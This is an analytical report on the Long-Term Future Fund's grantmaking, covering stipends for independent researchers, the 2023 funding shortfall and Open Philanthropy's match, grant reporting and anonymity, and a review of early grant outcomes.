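In 2023 the LTFF reported that applicants waited about two months on average, so a researcher on a six-month grant who wanted no gap in income would have had to reapply by the fourth month, perhaps before having any results to show. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, which is steady support by the fund's standards, but an employee on the same pay would not have had to wonder every six months whether it would continue.

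Critics can reasonably ask whether the fund kept talented people on grants when they could have been building a career. Grantees often have no manager to notice when a project is going badly and no colleagues to learn from. Parikh admitted in an appendix to Bergal and colleagues' report that the fund provided no health insurance, office or operations support, and that a grant often offered less financial security than a full-time job. The fund still expected grantees to work about as hard as they would for an organisation. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* says that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor".

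Parikh used these disadvantages to defend the size of the stipends. He wrote that some grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company, and that he expected the fund's grants to be lower than salaries at established AI safety organisations. He also pointed out that grantees had more freedom than many employees. His defence addresses the criticism that the fund paid too much, but a higher stipend does not provide grantees with a manager or a permanent post.

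Many grantees did not have a suitable job to go to. Joseph Bloom asked for $50,000 to spend six months studying how a type of AI model makes decisions in a simple simulated world. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought people were generally more productive in organisations than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at several. But he expected the competition to be so strong that none would hire Bloom. In that case, he thought it would be very good to pay Bloom to do the research independently.

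For people like Bloom, the realistic alternative to a grant may be a job outside AI safety. A six-month stipend lets them do useful research and build a record that helps with their next application. The managers said that many SERI MATS graduates used their grants this way. The case for a grant is weaker for someone who would otherwise accept a good research job. It also weakens with each renewal, because a researcher who still has no position after two years of grants may need something other than another grant.

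Training programmes can add to the problem. Parikh noted that an intern at an organisation can move more naturally into a job with a manager than a SERI MATS graduate can, and that many graduates went on to LTFF grants instead. He was puzzled that more organisations did not run large internship programmes. His best guess was that SERI MATS was much better at running them than an organisation trying for the first time, particularly at housing and supporting participants. If so, the field had become good at training researchers before it had enough jobs for them, and the LTFF was funding some of those without jobs.

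The fund also had a reason to support some researchers outside the largest employers. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues that AI companies pay for much of the technical safety work, and that people who hope to work for them may be reluctant to criticise them. Researchers with other sources of money can speak more freely. But a short grant gives only limited protection, because a researcher whose money runs out in four months may soon be applying to one of those companies.

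## Raising money and setting the bar: the 2023 shortfall

The LTFF's own income was hardly more secure than its grantees'. It kept its application form open whatever its balance, and received about 75 applications a month even when donations had almost stopped. A funder that issues targeted calls can delay a call until it has the money, or make it smaller, but an open fund that closes its form for three months turns away everyone who needs an answer in that time. When money ran short in 2023, the LTFF instead refused more applicants, kept applicants waiting and found more donors.

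### A fund without savings

The Long-Term Future Fund evened out its spending over months but not years. If it received an unexpectedly large donation in August, the managers might save some of it for September and October, but they would not normally save it for the following year. In a good year they would look for more applications and lower the funding bar, and in a bad year they would raise the bar or send applicants to other funders. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants it could over decades.

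The managers had three reasons for this policy. They did not consider themselves experts on when the field should spend its money, and they thought donors could decide this by giving to the fund in the years when it seemed the best option. They could not invest aggressively, so money in the fund's account would probably grow more slowly than money that individuals or large foundations kept. Donors had also objected when EA Funds was slow to spend.

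The policy left the LTFF with little in reserve by 2023. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal by Linch Zhang and Parikh from that August, put the fund's 2022 donations at $7.4 million. The fund paid out about $12 million that year, so roughly $4.6 million must have come from money it already had. It spent about $1 million a month in spring 2023, and on 3 July its reserves stood at $992,871.

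### How the money ran short

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the LTFF received more applications and competed with other longtermist organisations for the same donors. EA Funds thought falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies explained some of the drop in donations. By the summer of 2023, individuals were giving the LTFF roughly $100,000 a month, a tenth of what it had been spending.

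The managers raised the funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 because they judged that projects had to be better to deserve funding when less money was available across the whole field. Had they used the higher bar earlier in 2022, they would have refused 28% of the grants they made then, assuming they scored consistently. They raised it again to 2.9 in July 2023 because the LTFF itself was running out of cash.

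That summer they also put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that had passed the bar, which for applicants was much like a refusal.

Open Philanthropy changed its terms at about the same time. It had supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the LTFF's sister fund for movement-building, both worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised Parikh on how to run the programme.

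After FTX's foundation closed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted EA Funds to be more visibly independent. They hoped small projects would rely less on one foundation and feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds also wanted room to support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk to its reputation. Bergal and Daniel would step down as chairs, and Parikh would meet a different board member.

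Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months, until the end of January 2024, it would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. The LTFF needed $1.75 million from those donors to receive the full match. Open Philanthropy would not match money from any funder that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or that appeared to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel feared that matching such gifts would make the funds dependent on other major donors.

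The new terms gave the LTFF more independence but made its income less certain, because Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on individuals who had almost stopped giving. The managers had little practice at persuading them. Parikh estimated that the team spent about 100 times as long evaluating and comparing grants as raising money, and he thought it should spend more time on fundraising.

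### The August appeal

On 29 August, the LTFF asked the public for about $2.7 million over six months. Linch published the sum behind this figure.

| Six months from late August 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' operating costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
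| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |

To close the gap, donors would have to give another $2 million. The first $1.05 million would bring in the remaining $2.1 million of the match, and the other $0.95 million would be unmatched.

EA Funds had earlier underestimated the donations needed to cover the shortfall because it ignored the limit on the match. It put the shortfall at $3.84 million and said that $1.27 million in additional donations would cover it, since the match would triple their value. The fund already expected $720,000 from donors, so it would have reached the limit after another $1.03 million. With the full $1.27 million, it would still have been about $500,000 short.

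Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. The match raised this to $3.3 million, enough to spend $550,000 a month for six months, a little over half the $1 million monthly target. Zhang told donors that the LTFF was no longer very short of money for that period, although it could still make good use of more. His figure was cautious because it left out future regular donations and gifts that several large donors were considering.

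One potential donor, a LessWrong user, held back for another reason. They said they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety funding was really a way to advance AI capabilities. The managers could not promise that their work was harmless overall. With the match, the gift would have been worth up to $1.2 million, more than a quarter of the shortfall.

### What it cost to run the fund

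EA Funds spent about $700,000 on operations, or 2% of the $35 million its four funds paid out that year. Most of the cost came from the LTFF and its sister fund, because paying hundreds of individuals in many countries takes more work than sending large sums to a few charities. Between 60% and 80% of this money went to Effective Ventures for services such as legal checks, technology and payments. The rest covered Parikh's salary of about $100,000, contractors, and fund managers, who could charge $60 an hour.

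Many managers charged nothing, and those who worked for Open Philanthropy did their EA Funds work as volunteers. This made the fund look cheaper than it was. Habryka's staffing estimate implies about 3,100 hours of work a year, which would have cost $186,000 at the standard rate. Zhang proposed that LTFF donors cover $400,000 of operating costs a year.

Until then, every dollar the public gave had gone to grantees, and EA Funds had raised money for its running costs separately. Zhang thought it would be more honest to let donors see the full cost, and expected 94% to 97% of their money to reach grantees if they paid for operations too. The percentage would depend on how much the fund gave away. Running costs of $400,000 would be about 3% of grants at the 2022 level of $12 million, but 6% at $550,000 a month. Parikh expected costs to fall somewhat as grantmaking slowed, because many came from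 handling individual grants.

### What each extra sum would buy

Nearly three weeks before the appeal, Zhang and Parikh had published their fictional examples of what the LTFF would fund at different budgets. Each row of the table shows grants the fund would probably make only if it raised that much.

| Raised over six months | Funding bar | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Higher still | $55,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail; $4,000 for an expert to work with a biosecurity team for three weeks |
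| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year of interpretability research using language models; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research area; $58,000 to have a communications firm train staff at longtermist organisations |
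| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research; $2,000 for a student to present a paper at a conference |

The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises when the managers wrote this, so new donors would be paying for the projects in the $5 million row. Someone who gave because of the computer scientist in the top row would have misunderstood what their money was for, and the managers published the examples partly to correct that mistake. By 13 September, Zhang thought the fund could afford everything in the first two rows and about half of the third.

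The top row was not a realistic plan, because the managers expected that with only $100,000 to give away in six months, many of them would quit and the rest would mostly refer applicants to other funders.

It is hard to tell from the descriptions why the projects at $5 million are worse than those at $1 million, but the weaknesses are clearer in the lower rows. The computer scientist in the $7.5 million row had already received money to learn about machine-learning safety and had not achieved much. In the last row, the managers doubted that the student's paper would have much impact. Yet a bar of 2.0 had been normal until November 2022, so nine months earlier the LTFF had been willing to fund projects like those in the $7.5 million row. It had never spent $7.5 million in six months, though, because it used to receive fewer good applications.

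A reader pointed out a flaw in how the managers chose their examples. They picked applications at random from each group, so a $2,000 request was as likely to appear as a $170,000 one. But donors want to know where their money goes, and the larger requests use far more of it. The reader suggested making each application's chance of selection proportional to the amount requested.

### Was the fund really short of money?

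One sceptical donor noticed that the LTFF's website showed about $2 million in the bank. A manager confirmed that the balance was around $1.8 million but said this was misleading, because the fund had already promised some of the money to applicants. The published calculation of the six-month shortfall excluded reserves. Counting the roughly $1 million that was still uncommitted in July would have reduced the shortfall to about $3.1 million.

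The target is open to more serious doubt, because $1 million a month was Bergal's estimate of what the fund could usefully spend at a bar of 2.5. The size of the shortfall therefore depended on a judgement about which projects were good enough. The managers were also inconsistent about the amount, giving the six-month target as about $5 million in the list of examples but asking for $6 million in grants at the same bar in the appeal.

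Managers also disagreed about how much more money the fund needed. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked on safety standards for AI companies, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety applications he had reviewed in one batch. He thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million. Habryka considered the next $1.3 million, including the match, among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure about funding beyond roughly $2 million and had reservations about the fund's future.

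Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on grants for technical AI safety, and few of the LTFF's better applicants had approached it, so the fact that it had not funded the projects directly was only weak evidence against them. Other funders were also appearing, including Lightspeed Grants and Manifund. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that she would welcome them taking over the LTFF's role of considering almost anything at any time, partly because this would reduce the fund's workload.

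Later spending suggests that the shortage was real but the target may have been too high. Zhang and colleagues report $6.29 million in approved grants for the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024, or about $572,000 a month. By the end of that period, the bar had returned to its early 2023 level, on which Bergal had based her estimate of $1 million a month. The average includes the worst months of the shortage, so it does not show how much the fund was spending once the bar came down.

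### What the match changed

Under the old system of fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra dollar from the public by giving the LTFF a dollar less. Under the match, a private donation instead brought in more of Open Philanthropy's money. But Zabel said that this money would otherwise probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. The match moved money between two funders with similar aims and added little to the total.

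How much this mattered to a donor depended on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's other grants. Linch explained the calculation in reply to a comment on the appeal. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar at Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. Giving the LTFF $1 also moves $2 there from Open Philanthropy, and the total gain, measured in LTFF dollars, is:

1 + 2 × (1 − *v*)

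The fund receives $3 in either case, but the donation is worth $2.80 if *v* is 0.1 and only $1.20 if *v* is 0.9. The match would have put off a donor who thought Open Philanthropy used money better than the LTFF, because it would take money away from the funder they preferred.

The match also added less to the LTFF's final total than donors might have supposed. Donors had claimed the whole $3.5 million by 21 December, nearly six weeks before the deadline. Someone who gave $1,000 in September brought in $2,000 from Open Philanthropy, but without that gift a later donor could have claimed the same $2,000. The September donation mainly got the matching money to the fund a few months sooner, which was valuable while the fund was holding back grants. The sister fund had claimed only $1.3 million by then, so each dollar it received brought in two extra dollars. EA Funds advised donors who had no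 strong preference to give there instead.

The match may still have encouraged people to donate in the first place. The LTFF had expected $0.7 million from individuals in six months and received at least $1.75 million in less than five. During those months the managers also made a public appeal and published much more about their work, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the match.

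Parikh saw Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer of a match as some evidence that it valued the fund. One commenter replied that the match might be a parting gift. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar so far that about half of its earlier longtermist grants would have failed it, and the commenter thought the LTFF might have fallen below it too. Zabel wrote that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was funding none of EA Funds' grants, which fits the commenter's view, but it still paid for staff and administration, so the separation was incomplete.

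Independence was also supposed to make the fund more attractive to individual donors. One long-standing donor said that the LTFF and its sister fund had looked like a "slush fund" from which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures paid their friends, and hoped the separation would help. The donor later conceded that this impression might be outdated or unfair to the LTFF.

### Why the acceptance rate halved

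The LTFF's acceptance rate, counting desk rejections, fell from 37.4% in the period Bergal and colleagues cover to 19.3% in the following eleven months. The higher bar explains part of the fall. If a bar of 2.5 had removed 28% of all grants in the earlier period, the acceptance rate would have dropped to about 27%. The bar was 2.9 or higher for several months of the later period, which would have lowered the rate further.

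The managers thought that applications were unusually good in 2023, partly because of the SERI MATS graduates, which should have raised the acceptance rate. One manager believed that the fund was also getting more spam, which should have lowered it. But spam cannot explain much of the fall in the acceptance rate, because managers would have removed most of it at the first look, and the rate fell even more steeply among applications that got past that stage.

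The fund counted people who withdrew, some of whom had found money elsewhere, as applicants but not as grantees. If more people withdrew while waiting for an answer, the acceptance rate would fall even if the managers had not become stricter.

An acceptance rate is a poor guide to how demanding a funder is. FTX's foundation accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, but an LTFF manager thought its bar was, if anything, much lower than the LTFF's bar in 2023. The foundation's rate was low because it attracted many unsuitable applicants. Someone deciding whether to apply to the LTFF would have learned more from the fund's examples of projects near its bar.

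### Recovery and the case for reserves

Donations slowed after the first response to the appeal, rising from about $1.1 million towards the match in mid-September to $1.28 million in mid-November. Donors then gave the remaining $470,000 in about five weeks. As money came in, the managers lowered the bar from its September peak. In November 2023 they published a list of projects they had narrowly rejected, and by the following spring Zhang and colleagues were telling donors to read it as a list of projects the fund would narrowly accept.

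An applicant's chances had therefore depended on the month they applied. Parikh's gut feeling at the end of August was that $100 was as useful to the fund then as $140 would be three months later. Tyler Maule, a donor, found this hard to believe because it implied a return of about 160% a year. He argued that if it were true, the LTFF should borrow against the donations it expected in December. He offered to give the LTFF money immediately if it would pass on 20% more than he gave to the Animal Welfare Fund at the end of the year. Zhang was glad to have the option but warned that the December donations were uncertain, and that he would have to lower his forecast of them if the appeal failed.

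Maule also suggested paying grantees half the amount they had asked for and deciding on the rest three months later. The managers replied that a year's grant was already precarious, and that with only three months of money, many researchers would spend much of their time looking for a job and a project leader would struggle to hire. A volunteer organiser who commented on EA Funds' plans took the opposite view and said 30% of a budget was much better than a rejection. Parikh said the fund often adjusted budgets, but he did not want to offer so little that applicants would prefer to refuse but feel unable to.

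Reserves would have prevented some of these problems. If the managers had used a bar of 2.5 from January to October 2022, and the grants they refused had been of average size, they would have saved about $2.8 million, enough for nearly three months at $1 million a month. But they would have turned down projects that seemed well worth funding at the time, and few people in early 2022 expected money to become scarce.

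The managers' reasons for not saving look weaker after the 2023 shortfall. If Parikh's guess was even roughly right, the investment returns lost by keeping money in a bank account would have been trivial compared with the value of having cash that August. The managers were right that they could not predict the field's income, but that is also a reason to keep a few months' spending in reserve, because a fund that spends everything relies on donors to replace it in time. Their strongest reason was that donors dislike unspent money, since the LTFF could not survive without donors, though it might have persuaded them to accept a modest reserve with a stated limit.

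In the summer of 2023, the LTFF hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. By 2024, Zhang wanted large institutional and individual donors to give the fund a longer runway. In December 2024, *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* told donors that the fund probably needed "well over $1M annually".

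## Reporting grants to donors and the public

The LTFF asked donors to trust its managers, and most donors could judge them only by what they published about past grants. The managers mainly published payout reports, which described the grants made in a period and gave reasons for some or all of them. As the fund grew, the managers explained a shrinking share of their grants, and the payout reports stopped after spring 2024.

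### Three payout reports

| | April 2019 | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 21 | 327 | 141 |
| Total | $875,150 | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants with written reasons | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Who wrote the reasons | Usually the manager keenest on the grant | The manager responsible for the grant | Linchuan Zhang |

In 2019 the managers gave reasons for every grant, but how much each wrote depended on how much time they had. In the report EA Funds published, Matt Wage explained a $40,000 grant to the researcher Shahar Avin in two sentences. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave nearly the same personal reason each time, that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them.

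Oliver Habryka wrote much more. He thought effective altruism funders gave applicants too little feedback, so he gave his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend in public. He admitted that, of the grants he recommended in that round, he was least confident about $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety. He also recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner, though he doubted that Turner's line of research would make much progress on the central problems of AI alignment.

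Habryka posted the same material on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers disputed some of the grants and he answered their questions. One proposed grant was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific thinking, for medallists at mathematics olympiads. Habryka told readers that the weakest part of his case for it was that he did not know the applicant. A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to allow the grant.

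*Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) covers grants up to that month. Bergal and colleagues gave reasons for only 15 of them and described the others in one line each. They also published the fund's rule for setting stipends because their lawyers asked them to, which let readers challenge the rule. In the comments, one reader asked why the fund started from 70% of an industry salary when so many grantees were doing academic research. Another replied that universities compensate professors partly with prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer.

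For the last report, Zhang wrote up six grants and had the manager who led each evaluation check his account. The accounts covered shortcomings as well as successes. For example, Zhang and colleagues told donors that Robert Miles, who received $121,575, had released only one new video in the past year, and that his other projects were probably less valuable than his videos.

### Why highlighted grants mislead

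The 15 grants that Bergal and colleagues explained average about $107,000, nearly three times the average of about $37,000 for all grants the fund paid in that period. Large grants deserve more explanation because they use more of the donors' money. But someone who read only the explanations would have thought the fund mostly supported organisations and established researchers, when it mostly paid small stipends.

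Zhang and colleagues chose the six grants in the later report because they were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work. To show what one more donation would fund, they referred donors to Zhang's fictionalised applications near the funding bar.

Such lists gave new donors the information they most needed, but nobody could check them because the managers had changed the details. A reader could not look up a fictional researcher's earlier papers or find out a year later whether the project had worked. Donors therefore had no fully real examples of typical borderline grants, since the real grants they were shown were unusually interesting ones.

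The managers could have given donors a fair picture of the average grant by explaining ten real grants chosen at random from the 141. That would have taken only four more explanations than they wrote.

### Fewer explanations in exchange for more grants

As chair, Asya Bergal stopped requiring public payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting.

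The fund replaced the reports with a searchable database, which Caleb Parikh announced in October 2022 in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022). He thought the old reports were excellent, but they took managers a lot of time and came out too slowly. A database could show the grantee, the amount and a short summary soon after each payment, and help applicants see what kinds of project the fund supported. Parikh also suggested that managers might explain a few grants each month.

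Fund managers probably had to limit the time they spent writing up grants. If a manager needed two hours to write up each grant and agree the text with the grantee, writing up all 263 grants from the year to March 2023 would have taken 526 hours. That is between a fifth and two-thirds of the time that five part-time managers had for all their work that year.

The managers did not replace the full reports with shorter ones. Bergal had hoped they would publish their reasons for grants on their own initiative, but later wrote that this was obviously never going to happen without encouragement from her. Donors could see nothing about the January 2022 grants until the database opened in October, and no report explained any of them until at least July 2023.

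Several people told Bergal they were disappointed. She accepted that the fund had contributed less to public knowledge in order to make more good grants, but she still thought this was right for the LTFF. She believed that optional reporting in particular had brought in better applications.

The donors' case is strong because the LTFF's record, according to Parikh in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, came mostly from the judgement of particular people. A name and an amount reveal very little about someone's judgement. A donor would have learned much more from Habryka's reasons for supporting Turner, even if they disagreed with them. One person considering giving through EA Funds in early 2023 welcomed the database because he had been looking for more regular reports.

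Bergal's decision to drop the long reports saved hours that the managers badly needed. Letting grantees opt out saved little time, so that decision has to be justified by the applicants it attracted, and the fund had already found a less drastic way to reassure them. In the May 2021 report, EA Funds told people who disliked detailed write-ups to apply anyway, and said it showed grantees their write-ups before publishing them.

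### Anonymous and unreported grants

Some grantees asked the LTFF to withhold their names but let it list the amount and purpose. Others asked it to leave their grants out altogether.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed without a name | 69 grants, $2.06 million | 25 grants, $790,251 |
| Left out | 52 grants, $1.41 million | 13 grants, $529,819 |
| Share of paid grants without a public name | 37% | 27% |
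| Share of money without a public name | 29% | 25% |

The figure of 69 is a count of the entries marked "Anonymous" in the earlier report's list. The earlier percentages are approximate because that list includes a few grants the fund had approved but not yet paid.

By its own figures for the period, the fund listed 18% of grantees without a name and left out another 9%, so more than a quarter were not publicly named. Zhang gave a lower figure, writing of "the ~10% of our grants that are anonymous".

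Optional reporting probably added at most these 121 grants in the earlier period. The real number must be lower, since some of the grantees would have accepted publicity if the fund had required it.

By 2024, Zhang had turned slightly against anonymity for grantees. He believed the fund had introduced it for people with sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, for research that could be dangerous if published. He suspected that some grantees now asked for it just because having their funding source public can be annoying. He could understand this in each case, but thought it left everyone less informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

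The list in the earlier report partly supports Zhang's suspicion. Only three of the 69 anonymous entries are recognisably about biology or health security, the subjects where secrecy is easiest to justify. Many are for ordinary study, including $1,400 for an online course in machine learning. The largest is $250,000 for "a large conference hosting communities working on improving the long-term future". A large conference would be hard to keep secret, and donors had good reason to want to know who was running it.

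But there can be a good reason for a short description. One anonymous grantee was studying AI safety before joining the British civil service, and several others were working at think tanks or about to join one. Zhang thought in 2023 that a connection with effective altruism had become a moderate liability for a grantee working on American financial regulation. When a reader of the 2024 report asked why nearly all the grants were for technical work, someone from the fund replied that few people applied for policy grants and that effective altruism's reputation made such grants hard to publicise. The public list therefore probably understates how much the LTFF spent on policy.

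Anonymity is easier to justify for the $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. The researcher planned to look for vulnerabilities, propose solutions and persuade the people who could act on them. A public account of an unsolved vulnerability could help someone exploit it. The managers also thought this researcher could work discreetly, which academics often cannot do because they have to publish.

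Zhang and the grantee agreed to keep some details private, but he published the amount, the general purpose, the kinds of adviser he had consulted and his worry that the work carried risks even if done well. Donors learned more about this grant than about most grants with named recipients. But without a name, nobody outside the fund could check whether the managers or advisers had ties to the researcher, so donors had to trust Zhang on that important point.

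### The record after March 2024

The LTFF does not appear to have published a payout report on any grants after March 2024, although the list accompanying its last report includes 11 from that April. Grants from the period without a report total roughly $10 million, over a quarter of the nearly $35 million that the LTFF granted in its lifetime. This estimate subtracts from the lifetime figure the $17.5 million in the two later reports and the $7 million to $8 million in published figures for the years before 2022. It is crude, partly because the lifetime figure may leave out private grants.

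The database is the main source for these years, although EA Funds lists its coverage as ending in 2025, before the fund's last months. The fields Parikh announced cover only the basic facts of each grant, with no reasons, results or rejected applications. The short descriptions usually come from the applicants, so they record what people hoped to do. The database also omits private grants.

The entries can also be wrong, as Parikh warned when the database opened, and the lists in the payout reports have similar problems. Bergal and colleagues describe a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia for advice on regulating prediction markets, but their list shows $138,000 for him to "lobby the CFTC", the American regulator. They also give two costs, $54,543 and $72,000, for the same event for winners of a research contest. The amounts may reflect different stages or extra payments, but the managers don't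 explain the differences. The counts don't quite match either, since the 261 listed grants and the 52 left out make 313, not 327.

EA Funds was sometimes slow to correct its figures. A commenter on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* noticed that its reported 2022 total for its global health fund had risen from $4.8 million to $11 million. The correction took about a year, and the website did not warn readers in the meantime that the figure was incomplete. A researcher who downloaded the data before the correction would have missed more than half of the fund's grant money for that year.

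Donors who wanted information beyond the database had to rely on occasional posts or ask. In August 2025 a reader asked whether the LTFF still funded anything outside AI and biosecurity. Parikh replied, in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, that it rarely did and that even biosecurity grants had become relatively rare. This was important for donors to know, given the fund's broad name, and a regular report would have included it.

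### How other funders report

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports for the Transformative AI Fund, with totals by subject and grant size, an assessment of impact and a representative selection of write-ups. Grants that the fund and the grantee agree to keep private will be left out of the database but counted in the totals. These reports would correct several of the LTFF's faults, if "representative" means that staff don't just pick their favourites. Donors need the first report soon because an evaluation of the LTFF cannot be relied on for a new fund with a different team, as Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* points out.

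Manifund publishes most of the funding process as it happens, including how much each project has raised and which proposals nobody has funded. However, a project listed on Manifund's page for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was not necessarily funded by the LTFF. The page includes a journal of animal rights law, for example, which had asked several sources for support at once.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the results of each round. In *Is there an EA grants database?* (2022), sawyer listed it among the funders that made most or all of their grants public, but complained that the records were hard to search and combine. A newer website, *EA Grants Database*, brings several funders' records together and makes them easier to search, but it can't include information the funders never published. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are also harder to explain, because the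 S-Process combines several people's judgements.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, sends reports on its private funds only to their donors. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, this lets it support confidential projects. Donors to such a fund may learn more than the LTFF's donors did, but applicants and critics don't see the reports.

### What a donor should look for

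A donor first needs to know how many people applied, how many received money, and how many of those grants the report describes. Six accounts cover most of a fund's grants if it made ten, but only about 4% if it made 141. The donor also needs the number and total value of private grants. Readers can calculate the LTFF's undisclosed share only because it published both figures for the grants it left out.

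Rejected applications help show a fund's standards. In 2019 the LTFF's managers named two projects that they had recommended but the Centre for Effective Altruism had not approved. Naming everyone the managers themselves rejected would be unkind and might damage careers, but a fund can publish how often it rejected applications for each reason without naming anyone. Donors and future applicants would find it useful to know, for example, that a fund rejected half its applicants for weak plans and a tenth because another funder had already funded them. The LTFF's two later reports gave acceptance rates but did not break down the reasons for rejection.

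Readers can easily miss conflicts of interest in a list of grants. The database summary of one 2019 grant might be the applicant's own description, "Formalizing perceptual complexity with application to safe intelligence amplification". In the full write-up, Zhu disclosed that he had co-founded a company with the grantee, Anand Srinivasan, who had been its chief technology officer. Zhu may have known better than anyone how capable Srinivasan was, but donors needed to know about the connection to decide how much weight to give Zhu's praise.

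The same applies to people who judge the results. Zhang praised research on the inner workings of language models by a team that included an LTFF grantee, Logan Smith. A senior researcher who saw a draft objected that similar work at the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang published the objection without naming the researcher. A reader asked him to disclose it if the critic worked at Anthropic, and Zhang replied that the critic did not.

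A donor should also check whether the fund follows up on past grants, and who supplies the information. Parikh had not reviewed the results of the $72,827 workshop in Japan when he wrote about it. He later added that Conjecture, the company that received the grant, had told him some of the Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

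## Checking what the grants achieved

The LTFF made more than 820 grants, but only one published review appears to have looked at the results of a whole batch, and it covers 23 grants. Other outsiders examined how the fund made decisions, and the managers described the results of grants they chose to highlight.

### Sempere's review of 23 early grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) assessed grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after they were made. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and contacted few people, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation with a fifth of the effort. He checked whether each grant had achieved the purpose the fund's managers gave for it or, if the plan had changed, something about as valuable. He left out five other grants, worth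 $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected and six did worse. The success rate depends on how one classifies the remaining six grants and whether one counts grants or dollars.

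| Counted | Share that did as well as expected or better |
|---|---|
| All 23 grants | 48% |
| All the money | 41% |
| The 17 grants with enough evidence | 65% |
| The money in those 17 grants | 63% |

The success rate is 48% if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, and 74% if all six succeeded. The range is wider when measured in dollars, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants averaged about $48,000 and the others about $30,000.

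Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any of these figures, but did not show how he reached it. Counting the five excluded grants as failures would give a success rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money, but nothing in his review justifies counting them that way.

Sempere's searches probably missed some successes. At first he took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished, hard to interpret or hard to find. He also based some of his success ratings on the grantee's own account. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that it now supported itself, with 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere, who found the centre's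 Russian website hard to assess, judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better than the rest. But if a fund supported only people who had first done such work unpaid, it would exclude anyone who cannot afford to do that.

Sempere found the results intuitively disappointing, though he thought they might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant it was taking too little. Sempere's categories can't settle whether the results were good, because they compare each grant with what people expected of it and don't measure how much good it did. Suppose nine grants each achieve 1 unit of good, as expected, and a tenth achieves 200 when the managers had hoped for 1,000. The success rate is 90%, but the tenth grant produced 96% of the good.

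Sempere gave some of the managers a private version with his verdict on each grant, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He did not publish it because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgements might be wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of his ratings. He also warned against assuming that the fund of 2021 resembled the one he had reviewed, and by 2023 it had changed much more.

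### Giving What We Can's evaluation of the fund

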